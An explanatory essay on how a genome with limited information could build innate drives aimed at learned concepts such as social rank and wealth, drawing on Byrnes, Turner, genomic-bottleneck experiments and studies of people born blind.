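# How a Genome Could Build In Drives Aimed at Learned Concepts Such as Rank and Wealth

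## What it means for a drive to be aimed at a learned concept

An innate drive is an inherited disposition to find some kind of situation good or bad in itself. Hunger and the avoidance of pain are fairly easy to explain in principle, because an empty stomach and a burnt finger both send signals along nerves that grow in roughly the same place in every human body. Nearly everyone also cares about their standing among other people, and many care about being rich, but no nerve ending can detect rank or wealth. A child has to learn what they are, and what counts as having them depends on where and when the child grows up. If the desire for them is still partly inborn, then the genome (the full set of DNA instructions a person inherits) has somehow produced a drive toward something that no newborn brain represents.

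Suppose a man answers questions about repairing old radios on an internet forum, where he uses a made-up name and has never met the other members. One evening a stranger replies that his explanation is the clearest anyone has posted there in years, and he is so pleased that he spends the next evening writing three more. The online essay *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* uses cases like this to point out that people chase prestige on forums where nobody sees a face. The man heard no warm voice and saw no smile, only dark marks on a screen. The same compliment in a language he can't read would have done nothing for him. What inherited circuit could have recognised those marks as praise?

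Praise seems to work as a reward for people. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, a philosophical paper, argues that approval and disapproval have functioned as reinforcement and punishment since early in human history. But for approval to reinforce anything, some part of the brain has to distinguish it from everything else people say and write.

### Rewards, world models and two kinds of circuit

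In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those followed by an internal reward signal. The chess program AlphaZero learns this way, with the winning side getting +1 at checkmate and the losing side getting −1. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compare the brain's innate drives to this scoring rule, from which all of AlphaZero's strategy ultimately comes. Rewards are harder to specify for a brain. A programmer can write a test for checkmate because the board comes in a fixed format, with every square in a known place, but nobody can write a test for "they admire me" in terms of light falling on a retina.

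A brain can detect admiration only because it has a world model, the body of knowledge that it builds by learning and uses to interpret what is happening and predict what comes next. A learned concept is a pattern within that model that stands for something, such as "my boss" or "rich". Here, "concept" always means the pattern in a particular brain, not a category that exists in the world whether or not anyone has it in mind.

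Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, roughly divides the brain into parts that build this model and parts that supply the rewards. In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, which together make up more than 90% of the brain by volume, start out producing what amounts to noise and become useful only as they learn. The hypothalamus and brainstem, small structures deep in the brain, work from birth. They hold most of the innate circuits, meaning wiring whose function develops under genetic control and doesn't depend on learning what things mean. Byrnes's account differs from the blank slate because the genome specifies the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns at different ages, though not the content it learns.

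Some of the evidence for the innate half comes from experiments on cats in the 1920s, which *Recent advances in understanding the role of the hypothalamic circuit during aggression* describes. When a knife cut separated the forebrain from the structures behind it but left the hypothalamus and its downstream connections intact, the cats hissed and struck out with their paws at nothing. When the cut fell behind the hypothalamus, the rage disappeared. A full display of rage can therefore occur without the cortex. Chen and Macosko add newer evidence from atlases of the mouse brain, in a review that has not been peer-reviewed. The hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep regions have the greatest variety of neuron types, while the cortex and cerebellum have far more neurons but mostly repeat a limited set of types. This is the pattern we would expect if the deep regions hold hundreds of special-purpose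 circuits and the cortex holds many copies of a general-purpose one, although a count of cell types is fairly indirect evidence about which regions learn.

Researchers dispute how sharp the line is between drives with innate targets and drives with learned ones. *Ventromedial Hypothalamus and the Generation of Aggression* reviews research on a hypothalamic region that drives fighting in mice. In sexually inexperienced males, neurons there responded similarly to males and females. After brief sexual experience the responses diverged, which would not be expected of a hard-wired circuit. Krzywkowski, Penna and Gross (2020), in *Dynamic encoding of social threat and spatial context in the hypothalamus*, found neurons in the mouse ventromedial hypothalamus that fired both in the presence of a threatening animal and in the chamber where the mouse had earlier been defeated.

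Byrnes expects some plasticity in these regions. His standard example is a mouse circuit that works like a counter, making a male more aggressive the more fights he has won. He also allows for a grey area and minor exceptions, and says he isn't sure how mainstream his overall picture is. A neuron that responds to one particular chamber seems harder to fit into this picture than a counter, since the genome has no information about that chamber. But the finding doesn't solve the puzzle. If anything, it is a small, well-documented instance of it, in which something the mouse learned (that this is the place where it lost) has come to drive a circuit that also responds to threat.

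### The problem stated exactly

A drive is hard to aim at a learned concept because the concept has no neural address, meaning a location in the brain that development can predict. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) describes the world model as a vast collection of unlabelled entries, along the lines of "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". One of those patterns may stand for "my boss", but nothing marks it as such, and different neurons represent it in the next person's brain. The retina's output does have a neural address, because development reliably connects it to a visual area in the brainstem. The genome can therefore build a circuit there that reacts to, say, a dark shape growing overhead.

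Let *s* be the signals at the brain's neural addresses (tastes, pain, hormone levels, crude visual features) and *w* the activity of the world model. The genome can build a reward signal *r* that depends on *s*, so that *r* = *f*(*s*). For a drive to be aimed at a concept, *r* must also depend on *w*, specifically on whether *w* is in the set *C* of states that mean "they admire me" to a given person. *C* differs from brain to brain and has no members at birth. The problem is how *r* comes to track *C* when nothing in the genome specifies *C*.

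In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), Byrnes gives the example of an acquaintance called Rita, who says something about politics that seems to imply she thinks the listener is stupid. The remark hurts. Saying that the genome wires the right neurons to the right innate circuit only restates what needs explaining, because the neurons that encode Rita, politics and implication took on those roles within the listener's lifetime. Learning may find the connection, but a learning algorithm needs a reward or error signal that marks when an insult has really happened, so a complete explanation must also say which circuit produces that signal and from what inputs.

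Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that learned concepts are largely inaccessible to the genome. Byrnes thinks that learned predictors, which take the world model's activity as input and train on innate signals, can connect innate drives to these concepts. Adam Marblestone, writing in *Asterisk*, finds this theory promising but far from validated in its details. Byrnes concedes that someone could instead take the puzzle as a reason to reject the premise that the cortex learns from scratch.

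He calls the puzzle a kind of symbol grounding problem, which can be confused with an older problem of the same name. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad asked how symbols get their meaning. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them mean. A computer that only shuffles symbols according to their shapes would be in the same position. Harnad proposed tying the elementary symbols to perception. The system would keep analogue copies of what reaches the senses and use feature detectors to pick out the members of a category, so that "horse" names whatever the horse detector responds to. He thought some detectors might be innate, but evolution could hardly have anticipated every category that people need, so experience has to supply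 most of them.

A brain could completely solve Harnad's problem of connecting symbols to the world and still lack a drive aimed at a learned concept. Sight, hearing and years of office life might connect someone's concept of a promotion to actual promotions, yet the person might still not care about getting one. A drive also needs a link between the concept and the innate circuits that issue rewards, and those circuits can't use a concept's meaning merely because the cortex can.

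### What "a built-in drive for rank" could mean

People who say that humans have a built-in drive for rank may have quite different things in mind.

Someone who says that humans have an innate drive for rank may mean a drive triggered by sensory cues. An innate circuit detects simple cues, such as smiles or faces turned toward oneself, and produces a reward. The circuit doesn't represent rank itself. The cues serve as proxies for rank because they usually accompanied high standing in the conditions humans evolved in.

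Or they may mean a drive for a feeling. This is closer to Byrnes's "drive to feel liked / admired", which he thinks is nearly universal and strongest toward people one also likes or admires. The reward is tied to a person's sense that somebody thinks well of them, and many things can produce that sense, including a forum post.

On the most demanding reading, a drive aimed at rank has the concept of rank as its target. A person with this drive wants high rank, as their own world model represents it, and will use whatever they know to get it.

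The three drives usually produce the same behaviour, but they differ when somebody hires a roomful of actors to admire him. The smiles and attentive faces are real, so a cue-triggered drive rewards him even though he knows they are acting. A drive for the feeling rewards him only as far as he manages to feel admired, and it would give him a reason to take a pill that made him forget he had hired anyone. A drive aimed at the concept doesn't reward him, and it would give him no reason to take the pill, because forgetting doesn't raise his standing. Real people would probably show some of each response.

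The best case for the concept reading comes from the essay that used the forum example. The essay compares status with male sexual preferences, which look like a collection of near-sensory tastes, since learning that an attractive woman is infertile does not make her less attractive. The author cannot think of a similar collection of tastes for status. Its markers vary enormously between cultures and subcultures and keep changing, yet people still pursue status through careers that take decades and had no counterpart in the ancestral environment.

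Some of the objections from readers of *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* hold up well. One reader suspected that the target had been chosen after the fact, since people call whatever humans turn out to seek "status". Learning that grooming marks status among some primates had not made that reader want to be groomed. Another commenter pointed out that the essay conflates several properties of a motive. The evidence shows that the motive draws on a world model and involves planning over years, but not that it has a single, precisely specified target, which nobody has defined well enough to check. Byrnes replied that the desires he has in mind can differ from a desire for status as people normally understand it, and mentioned that people might get hooked on flattering digital friends. If that happened on a large scale, it would support the feeling reading.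 Status may also be more than one thing, since Zeng, Cheng and Henrich, in *Dominance in Humans*, distinguish dominance, which rests on threat, from prestige, which rests on competence or usefulness to others.

### Wanting rank as a means

The genome doesn't need to build in a drive for rank if people want rank only for what it brings. According to *Psychological Foundations of Human Status Allocation* (2020), an individual's rank in a group determines their access to food, territory, mates, cooperative partners and influence. An animal with drives for food and sex and enough intelligence could work out that rank is useful and pursue it the way people pursue a driving licence. Philosophers call this instrumental wanting, as opposed to intrinsic wanting, which is wanting a thing for itself.

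Byrnes argues against a purely instrumental account of the desire for admiration with a thought experiment about himself. He would be much more pleased to learn that the actor Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than to learn the same about an obscure government official, even if the official could help him far more. He adds that children crave admiration from a remarkably young age, in situations where it gets them nothing obvious. He also notes that people differ greatly in this desire, and that some psychopaths seem to lack it altogether. That looks more like the variation in sensitivity to pain than like a learned trick such as scratching an itch with one's fingernails, which practically everyone picks up.

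These observations are evidence against deliberate calculation, but weaker evidence that the drive is innate, because a person can come to want something for itself without having been born wanting it. If praise regularly arrives just before food, comfort or safety, a person can come to value praise without having the later benefit in mind. Small children depend on the goodwill of adults for practically everything, so they get plenty of this training very early. The argument from individual differences has a similar weakness, since learned habits also vary a great deal. The Tom Hanks example shows that the wanting is intrinsic, but we need other evidence to tell whether it is also inborn.

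### Hunger, spiders and money

Hunger is the easiest case because its trigger is a state of the body, which the brain can detect through channels that development can lay down in advance. Byrnes describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that becomes active when the body is undernourished. These neurons produce the sensation of hunger, start rewarding the cortex for getting food, slow growth, reduce fertility and dull pain. Learned concepts come in later, when a hungry adult thinks of a particular restaurant and books a table as a means of getting food. Nothing in the hypothalamus has to recognise the restaurant. *The neuroscience of unmet social needs* (Tomova, Tye and Saxe, 2021) explains John Cacioppo's well-known comparison of loneliness to hunger or thirst, which he made because loneliness signals a need to act and repair what is lacking. The comparison describes well what the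 signal does once it exists, but it is less helpful for explaining how the signal starts, because no chemical in the blood measures the state of a person's friendships.

Fear of spiders falls between a cue-triggered drive and a drive aimed at a concept. Byrnes supposes that the brainstem contains a crude visual detector for things that skitter. It fires at centipedes and harmless spiders, and it misses a venomous spider that looks odd and keeps still. But people also get jumpy when told there is a spider behind them, and a visual detector can't respond to words. The reaction has spread from the cue to the concept. The cue still triggers it, since people can flinch at a spider they know is rubber. The case matters for rank because it shows that a drive can begin with a simple cue and later look, from the outside, very much like a drive aimed at a concept. The forum poster's pleasure might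 have a similar history, but observing the adult can't show whether it does.

The wish to be rich has no cue to start from. A bank balance is a number, and humans haven't had bank balances for nearly long enough for selection to build a detector for them. Money is also the textbook example of a means, so the instrumental account explains the wish to be rich better than it explains the wish for admiration. It is worse at explaining why some people keep accumulating money long after they have run out of things to buy. The economist Robin Hanson, in the blog post *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, suggests that humans evolved to use their own absolute wealth as a gauge of their rank in the wider community. Before the industrial revolution, he says, there were few lasting differences in average wealth between societies, so the gauge would have been fairly accurate. If this speculative idea is right,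 the real target of the wish to be rich is rank, which the brain estimates from wealth. But that estimate needs some circuit that responds to how much a person owns, which is itself a learned concept.

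## How much a genome can specify

A genome might lack a detector for wealth because it has no room for one. We can check this fairly directly, since biologists have counted the letters in the human genome and roughly estimated the number of connections in a brain.

### The size of the genome and the size of the brain

DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, and each position holds one of four. Specifying one of four options takes 2 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. *The complete sequence of a human genome* (2022) gives a gapless sequence of 3,054,815,472 base pairs without the Y chromosome, and adding the Y brings the total to about 3.1 billion. A human genome can hold at most about 6.2 billion bits, or roughly 0.8 gigabytes. Everyone inherits two copies, one from each parent, but they are so similar that the second adds very little information.

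Much of this DNA probably does nothing that matters to the body. One way to find the part that matters is to look for places where natural selection has removed mutations, which happens only where mutations do harm. By this test, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* puts the functional share between 7.1% and 9.2%. Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, use variation among living people to estimate that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that doesn't code for proteins. The ENCODE project assigned a function to 80% of the genome. *Mutational Load and the Functional Fraction of the Human Genome* (Galeota-Sprung, Sniegowski and Ewens, 2020) contrasts this with the ceiling of about 15% that comparisons of DNA sequences suggest. The figures differ mostly because ENCODE defined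 function as biochemical activity, such as proteins binding to a stretch of DNA, whether or not losing it would do harm. At 8.2%, the functional part holds about 500 million bits, which have to specify the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain.

The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, according to Zador (2019) in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains*. Identifying one target among 10^11 neurons takes log₂ 10^11, or about 37 bits, so listing every synapse's target would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits. The cortex alone has about 10^10 neurons, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*. Using that number lowers the requirement to 33 bits per synapse and 3.3 × 10^15 bits in total.

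Either list is more than 500,000 times too long to fit in the whole genome. These figures are approximate, and neurons connect mostly to others nearby, so identifying a target takes fewer bits. But even at one bit per synapse, the list would be about 16,000 times too long.

The genome of a small enough animal can hold a complete wiring list. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of which neuron connects to which takes 302² bits, or about 91,000. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Zador notes that the wiring is largely the same from one worm of an inbred strain to the next.

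### What a short rule can do

A genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but it could still encode a short rule that generates the wiring. For example, the rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" wires a grid of any size. A genome of *n* bits can produce at most 2^*n* different wiring patterns, so it cannot produce nearly all of the conceivable patterns for a human brain, but those it can produce may be very intricate.

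Some of the rules that brains use are well known. Growing nerve fibres find their partner cells by the molecules on those cells' surfaces, and many brain regions repeat the same module. A rule can also specify how to learn. Zador's example, "find the network that plays Go as well as possible", is short, although the resulting network contains a great deal learned from playing games. Rewards are similarly compact, and researchers have evolved them in simulations.

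Zador suspects that the genome's small size may even help, because a tight limit favours general wiring rules over ones that fit a single situation. He points out that evolution could have made the human genome much larger, since the marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as large. But a longer genome may be mostly repetition, which weakens the comparison.

### Compressing a network through an artificial genome

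Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a short rule can produce a network that is good at a particular task before any training. They used two artificial neural networks. The first did the task, such as reading handwritten digits. The second, the "genomic network", took the labels of two neurons in the first and output the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of neurons generated the whole task network. The genomic network was far smaller than the task network, so it couldn't store each connection separately.

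The researchers framed the problem as minimising

*J* = *E*₀(*G*) + *γH*(*G*),

where *G* is the artificial genome, *E*₀ is the task network's error before training, *H* is the genome's complexity and *γ* sets how much complexity counts against performance. In practice they chose a size for the genome and then reduced the error. In each round they trained the task network briefly, trained the genomic network to reproduce the resulting connections, and used its imperfect copy as the starting point for the next round. For the digits they did this 500 times.

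The full digit-reading network had 636,010 parameters (adjustable numbers). A genomic network with 1,973 parameters could generate a version that read 94% of new digits correctly without further training, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers shuffled the generated connection strengths, accuracy fell to chance, so the performance depended on which neurons were connected and how strongly. Results on other tasks varied a good deal.

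| Task | Compression | Performance without training | Performance after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% correct | 98% correct |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% correct | 98% correct |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% correct | 89% correct |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | close to the trained score | about double the starting score |
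| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | close to the trained score | moves forward, often by tumbling or sliding |

The BeamRider figure is the most striking but perhaps the least informative, since ordinary training only doubled the score and there may have been little skill to preserve. On HalfCheetah, a harder control problem, networks kept nearly all of their performance at a much milder compression, and performance declined gradually beyond that. The cheetahs with compressed networks also ran in the usual way, while many of those trained from random connections learned to flip over and glide on their backs.

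The compression improved initial performance but did not make learning faster. On the photographs, compressed networks improved at the same rate as random networks that had reached the same level. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on a clothing-recognition task, but a genome trained on the photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying the entire network did.

It's less clear how much these experiments tell us about evolution, because the procedure writes what each network learned back into the genome, which natural selection can't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the net effect resembles Darwinian evolution. The experiments show that compact rules for skilled networks exist, but not that evolution would find them.

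The compression is also far short of the 500,000-fold that a human brain would need. The researchers respond that the required genome grows slowly, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each neuron's label. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) gives this some support. On both of its test tasks, networks generated from a compact code handled larger modules and harder problems better than directly trained networks did. Nobody has shown that this trend continues to networks near the size of a cortex.

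### The genome as a generative model

In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to a variational autoencoder, a kind of neural network that learns to produce new examples of whatever it was trained on. For example, such a network could be trained to compress thousands of pictures of horses into a small middle layer and then rebuild them. The middle layer is too small to hold the pictures themselves, so it comes to hold something more like the ways in which horses vary, which lets the network generate pictures of new horses. In the comparison, evolution corresponds to the compression, DNA to the middle layer, and an embryo's development to the rebuilding.

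Mitchell and Cheney prefer this picture to the familiar blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the building, whereas most inherited traits depend on many genetic variants and most variants affect several traits. They borrow an image from the biologist Conrad Waddington, who drew development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys. The landscape is a sheet of canvas pulled into shape from below by ropes, and the pegs holding the ropes are genes. Many genes together shape each part of the canvas, and each gene affects many parts. The genome doesn't need to describe how proteins fold or how cells stick together, because these follow from physics. It only has to constrain those processes enough that a cat embryo becomes a cat.

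The comparison also helps with the objection that counting bits of DNA leaves out the rest of what a fertilised egg inherits. The egg also contains proteins, and chemical marks on its DNA affect which genes are active. Mitchell and Cheney reply that the previous generation's genome directed the making of these too. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Human Genome’s Tangled Physicality May Confound AI* (2026) gives a different reason for caution. Cells use the same stretch of DNA differently depending on their type, their history and signals from their neighbours, so the genome isn't a program that gives the same output every time. The bit count still limits how many genomes there can be, but it's a poor measure of how much any one genome can do.

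The generative model is so far an analogy, and Mitchell and Cheney list its "data format" among the open questions. If they are broadly right, we shouldn't expect to find a stretch of DNA that describes rank. The genes involved would shape development so that a brain growing up among other people tends to end up wanting rank, though this doesn't explain how the brain comes to want it.

### An inherited burrow

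The burrows of *Peromyscus* mice show how elaborate an inherited behaviour can be. The oldfield mouse digs a long entrance tunnel down to a nest, then a second tunnel that rises from the nest and stops just below the surface, so that it can break out at the back if a snake comes in at the front. Its close relative, the deer mouse (*Peromyscus maniculatus*), digs a short burrow with no escape tunnel. In *Discrete genetic modules are responsible for complex burrow evolution in Peromyscus mice*, Weber, Peterson and Hoekstra (2013) put laboratory-bred mice that had never touched sand into large sand-filled boxes, and each species dug its own kind of burrow. Oldfield mice do so even when deer mice raise them, and they start at 19 days old, before weaning, according to Hoekstra and Robinson (2022) in *Behavioral genetics and genomics*.

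The two species can interbreed, so Weber and colleagues could trace the differences to parts of the genome. First-generation hybrids dug like oldfield mice. The researchers crossed these hybrids back to deer mice and tested 272 of the offspring. Three regions of the genome together accounted for about 15% of the variation in entrance tunnel length, and one region on another chromosome affected whether a mouse dug an escape tunnel. Some mice inherited one feature without the other.

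In the preprint *A single genetic locus lengthens deer mouse burrows via motor pattern evolution* (2023), Harringmeyer, Hu and colleagues bred one region of the oldfield mouse genome into deer mice, and average burrow length rose from 11.0 to 13.6 cm. They filmed the mice through a clear tube and found that the region made them use more of the backward kicks that throw loose sand out of the tunnel, but didn't make them dig for longer. Oldfield mice also spend more time digging than deer mice do, which suggests a stronger drive, but the DNA behind that difference must lie outside this region.

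These studies map the differences between two species that both already dig, so they don't measure how many bits a genome needs to specify digging itself. Hoekstra and Robinson say that researchers have yet to identify the causal genes, and they doubt that any gene is "for burrowing". Still, given the mice, it is hard to argue that a genome is too small to specify complicated behaviour. A genome may be able to specify digging because a kick depends on muscles and spinal cord circuits, which develop in much the same place in every mouse.

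### Having enough bits and having an address

By comparison, picking out a concept would take very little information. Suppose that an adult has 100,000 concepts, and that each one sits at the same numbered position in every human brain. Since log₂ 100,000 is about 16.6, 17 bits would be enough to pick out "rich", and nine base pairs can hold that. Picking out the targets of a hundred different drives would take 1,700 of the roughly 500 million bits in the functional genome. Growing the connections to those targets would take more, but the genome already guides nerve fibres to many fixed places.

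But the number is useful only if it refers to the same thing in everybody, and according to Byrnes, learned concepts aren't represented by the same neurons in every brain. Place cells, which Zador discusses, are a simple example. They are neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, and each one typically fires when the animal is in one particular spot. Rat pups form them the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to form them is innate. But which cell goes with which spot is learned, and new assignments form whenever the animal enters a new environment. A genome could connect a drive to the hippocampus, but it couldn't pick out the cell that will fire in the corner where a particular rat finds food.

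This difficulty did not arise for the genomic network in the digit experiment, because Shuvaev and colleagues gave every neuron a fixed label, including the ten output neurons. The neuron for "seven" was in the same position every time, so 1,973 numbers were enough to connect the right pen strokes to it.

A larger genome wouldn't solve the problem if concepts lack fixed addresses. Identical twins start with the same DNA, so any address written in it is the same for both. But Mitchell and Cheney note that development varies even between genetically identical animals raised in practically identical conditions, and human twins also have different experiences. If "rich" ends up in different neurons in each twin, no single address can be right for both, however many bits the genome uses to specify it. The connection between the drive and the concept would have to form while each twin's brain develops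 and learns.

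## The argument that learned concepts are out of the genome's reach

If DNA cannot encode a single location that would hold the concept "rich" in both twins' brains, perhaps no inherited circuit can respond to the thought of being rich. In *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) reached roughly this conclusion about a long list of things people think and care about.

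He got there by way of AI. Suppose a developer wants to build an AI that cares about trees. The AI will probably learn a concept of a tree, so the developer could try to write a rule that reads off the number of trees in the AI's world model and rewards the AI when the number goes up. But the developer has to write the rule before training starts, when the world model is still empty and nobody knows which parts of the network will come to represent trees, or in what form. Turner thinks the genome has the same difficulty with a brain. His argument runs as follows:

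1. People learn concepts such as death, family and status. These concepts belong to a world model that is probably in the cortex, and the cortex probably starts out with random local connections.
2. A learned concept does not form at a predictable neural address. Even the broad area that processes language varies from person to person.
3. An inherited circuit can detect a thought only if development can connect the circuit to the place where the thought occurs.
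4. So the genome cannot specify a circuit that fires when a person is thinking about death and stays quiet when they aren't.

The same reasoning applies to thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner, one's own family, and whether someone else has higher status. If Turner is right about status, a drive for rank can't come from a hardwired circuit that detects the thought "I outrank her" and releases a reward.

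### What the argument allows

Turner accepts that the genome can build circuits that detect patterns in sensory input, such as one that responds to cute faces and triggers a reward. The genome also helps to produce every concept an adult has, because it sets how the brain learns, much as a programmer who writes the training code helps to produce the trained network.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, found the claim hard to assess because what one person calls a "roundabout method" another might call "directly specifying". Turner has tried to clarify the distinction using the example of neurons in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Nearly everyone develops them, but in his usage the genome doesn't directly specify them, because each brain learns them from what it sees.

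An evolutionary psychologist objected that the argument would rule out far too much, since genomes build spines and hearts without ever scanning a finished one to work out how. The comparison seems to fail because genes shape a spine by acting in the cells that become it, but they don't specify which neurons will come to represent the concept of rank through experience. Quintin Pope, who worked out many of these ideas with Turner, answered that they were describing a constraint on how genes can shape values, and had never doubted that genes do shape them.

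Turner concludes that at least one of three things must be true: the genome has found a way to reach learned concepts that AI developers could also use, it has found a way that they can't use, or it cannot directly address the vast majority of the interesting things that go on in human thought. He argues for the third, which he thinks would be very important for people trying to give an AI particular goals. But "the vast majority" leaves room for exceptions. Rank is a reasonable candidate because natural selection has had a long time to work on social animals, so someone could accept Turner's conclusion in general but doubt it for rank.

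He has also changed his mind several times about how likely the exceptions are. He first gave less than a 4% chance that evolution had produced a circuit that checks whether someone is thinking about other people. After talking with Ngo, he put the chance that the genome accesses "several interesting mental events" at about 8%. In August 2022 he lowered it to 3%, partly because of an argument the psychologist Daniel Lehrman made in the 1950s. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had held that chicks hatch with an inborn tendency to peck. Lehrman replied that pecking grows out of movements the chick makes inside the egg, and that calling it innate adds nothing to our understanding of how it develops. This is a good reason to look beyond the label "innate", but a fairly weak reason to lower the estimate, since a circuit that reached a learned concept would also have a developmental history.

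In October 2024 Turner raised his estimate to 30% because of gradient routing, a method of training artificial networks in which chosen examples change only a chosen part of the network, so that what the network learns from them ends up there. A developer who uses it doesn't need to find a concept after training, because they have already decided roughly where it would go. Turner isn't sure that a genome can steer learning in the cortex this way, but he now thinks it's possible.

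### Whether concepts form in predictable places

Byrnes thinks the exact neurons for a concept differ between people, but he allows that most people may well keep the concept of death in the same part of the temporal lobe, perhaps even within a millimetre or so. A cubic millimetre of human cortex holds roughly 20,000 neurons, so a location that precise would supply about 19 of the 33 bits needed to single out one neuron. The remaining 14 would have to come from somewhere else, presumably from learning.

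One reader of Turner's essay proposed that the whole layout of concepts in the cortex might be predictable. Concepts with related meanings tend to sit near each other, so if the distances between them are much the same in everyone, the layout is fixed except for its orientation. The places where signals from touch and sight enter the cortex would fix the orientation. The genome could then connect a drive to the place where the concept "person" should be.

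Turner had already considered a similar idea and rejected it because of people born blind. Their cortex develops dramatically different functional areas, he says, so the concept of a person should end up somewhere else, and a circuit connected to its usual place would fail to detect it. If that circuit were an important cause of people caring about each other, people born blind would care less about others, but they don't. So the circuit either doesn't exist or does little to make people care about each other.

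In *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex does not require visual experience*, Van den Hurk, Van Baelen and Op de Beeck (2017) scanned the brains of 14 people blind from birth while they listened to sounds associated with faces, bodies, objects and scenes. The four kinds of sound produced different patterns of activity in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the brain, where sighted people have areas that respond mainly to faces, bodies or places. These patterns were similar enough to those in sighted people to predict which category of picture a sighted person was looking at. This was also true of the participants born without eyes.

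Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) obtained a similar result with touch, in *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity in the lateral fusiform gyrus*. People born blind felt 3D-printed faces and other objects while lying in a scanner. The faces produced a stronger response than the other objects in the lateral fusiform gyrus, the strip of cortex where sighted people have their best-known face area. The researchers suggest that a region's long-range connections to the rest of the brain help determine where the face area forms.

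But some experience of faces seems to be necessary for face areas to develop in the brain. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro, Schade and colleagues, 2017) describes monkeys raised without seeing faces, because their human carers wore welding masks. The monkeys developed areas that responded to other categories, but no face areas. The study used only a few animals, and their face areas may have formed and then faded from lack of use.

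These findings fit together fairly well if development fixes roughly where a category will be represented and experience then shapes what develops there. People born blind have plenty of experience of faces through touch and voices. Later work points in the same direction without settling the matter. Kosakowski and colleagues (2022), in *Selective responses to faces, scenes, and bodies in the ventral visual pathway of infants*, found category-selective responses in babies between two and nine months old. That is early, but even a two-month-old has already seen a great many faces. Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, reviewed well-known cases, including blindness, in which a deprived brain region supposedly takes on a new function. They argued that these cases mostly show abilities the region already had in some form.

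Turner's example from blindness is therefore weaker than he thought. The person concept may not move very far in someone born blind, and if it doesn't, a circuit connected to the usual place would still receive relevant signals. But this doesn't show that the genome can reach the concept of rank. A brain scanner measures blood flow in small blocks of tissue, each with hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two people can have matching face areas without any matching neurons inside them. Faces, bodies and places are also much closer to the senses than rank is. A connection to the face area might signal to an inherited circuit that somebody is present, but it wouldn't distinguish a subordinate from a boss or reveal what either of them thinks.

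### Picking out a concept by examples

Most of the replies to Turner concern his assumption that a detector needs an address. One commenter asked readers to imagine that the genome somehow encodes ten pictures of trees. Once the brain has learned about the world, an inherited process presents the pictures and looks for the neuron that responds most strongly to them. Let *a*ᵢ(*x*) be the response of neuron *i* to picture *x*. The process then picks the neuron with the largest value of

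*a*ᵢ(*x*₁) + *a*ᵢ(*x*₂) + … + *a*ᵢ(*x*₁₀).

The rule doesn't specify where the tree neuron is, so it works just as well if the neuron is somewhere else in another person's brain. The commenter didn't think brains literally store such pictures, and expected any real version to be far more compressed. The general idea is to specify a concept by conditions it has to meet, such as responding to certain cases, without defining exactly what falls under it.

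The number of examples could be small. If an adult has 100,000 concepts and each example rules out half of those that remain, 17 examples are enough to leave one. Real examples would rule out fewer concepts because they overlap. Ten pictures of trees are usually also pictures of leaves, daylight and the outdoors, so the set would need some bare trees and some leaves without a tree.

Death is harder to specify than trees because there is no picture of it to store. The commenter suggested that the genome could pick it out by its relations to other things: death follows serious illness and pain, resembles dreamless sleep, and leaves other creatures unable to do anything. Turner replied that several of these ideas are just as inaccessible as death. This is a serious problem for some of them, such as other creatures losing their power to act, but less so for pain, which the genome can refer to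 directly. A specification like this can work only if its chain of conditions ends in signals that an inherited circuit receives.

Turner's broader answer was that schemes like this resemble many proposals for controlling AI, which sound plausible until somebody tries them. He still gave them a 4–8% chance of explaining a significant part of human mental life, to allow for evolution's enormous number of attempts and for clever solutions he hadn't thought of.

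Pope objected that concepts of death vary too much between cultures for the genome to locate them with a fixed set of examples. He also argued that if the genome could locate the concept and attach fear to it, children should start to fear death soon after they understand what it is. But children, he noted, often have to be told that death is bad and that the dead person hasn't just gone to sleep or moved far away. He thought people could work out that death is bad from everything else they want, just as he would hate to have his arm turn into a balloon animal even though evolution obviously didn't prepare him for that.

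The commenter accepted that the fear of death might come from other fears, but didn't see cultural variation as a problem, because the concept only has to keep the features that mattered to our ancestors. A person who believes in ghosts still knows that a dead lion can't hurt anyone, and that dying greatly limits what someone can do. This seems right as far as it goes, but Pope's point about children is harder to answer. It concerns when the fear appears, and a process that picks out a concept by examples ought to work soon after the concept has formed.

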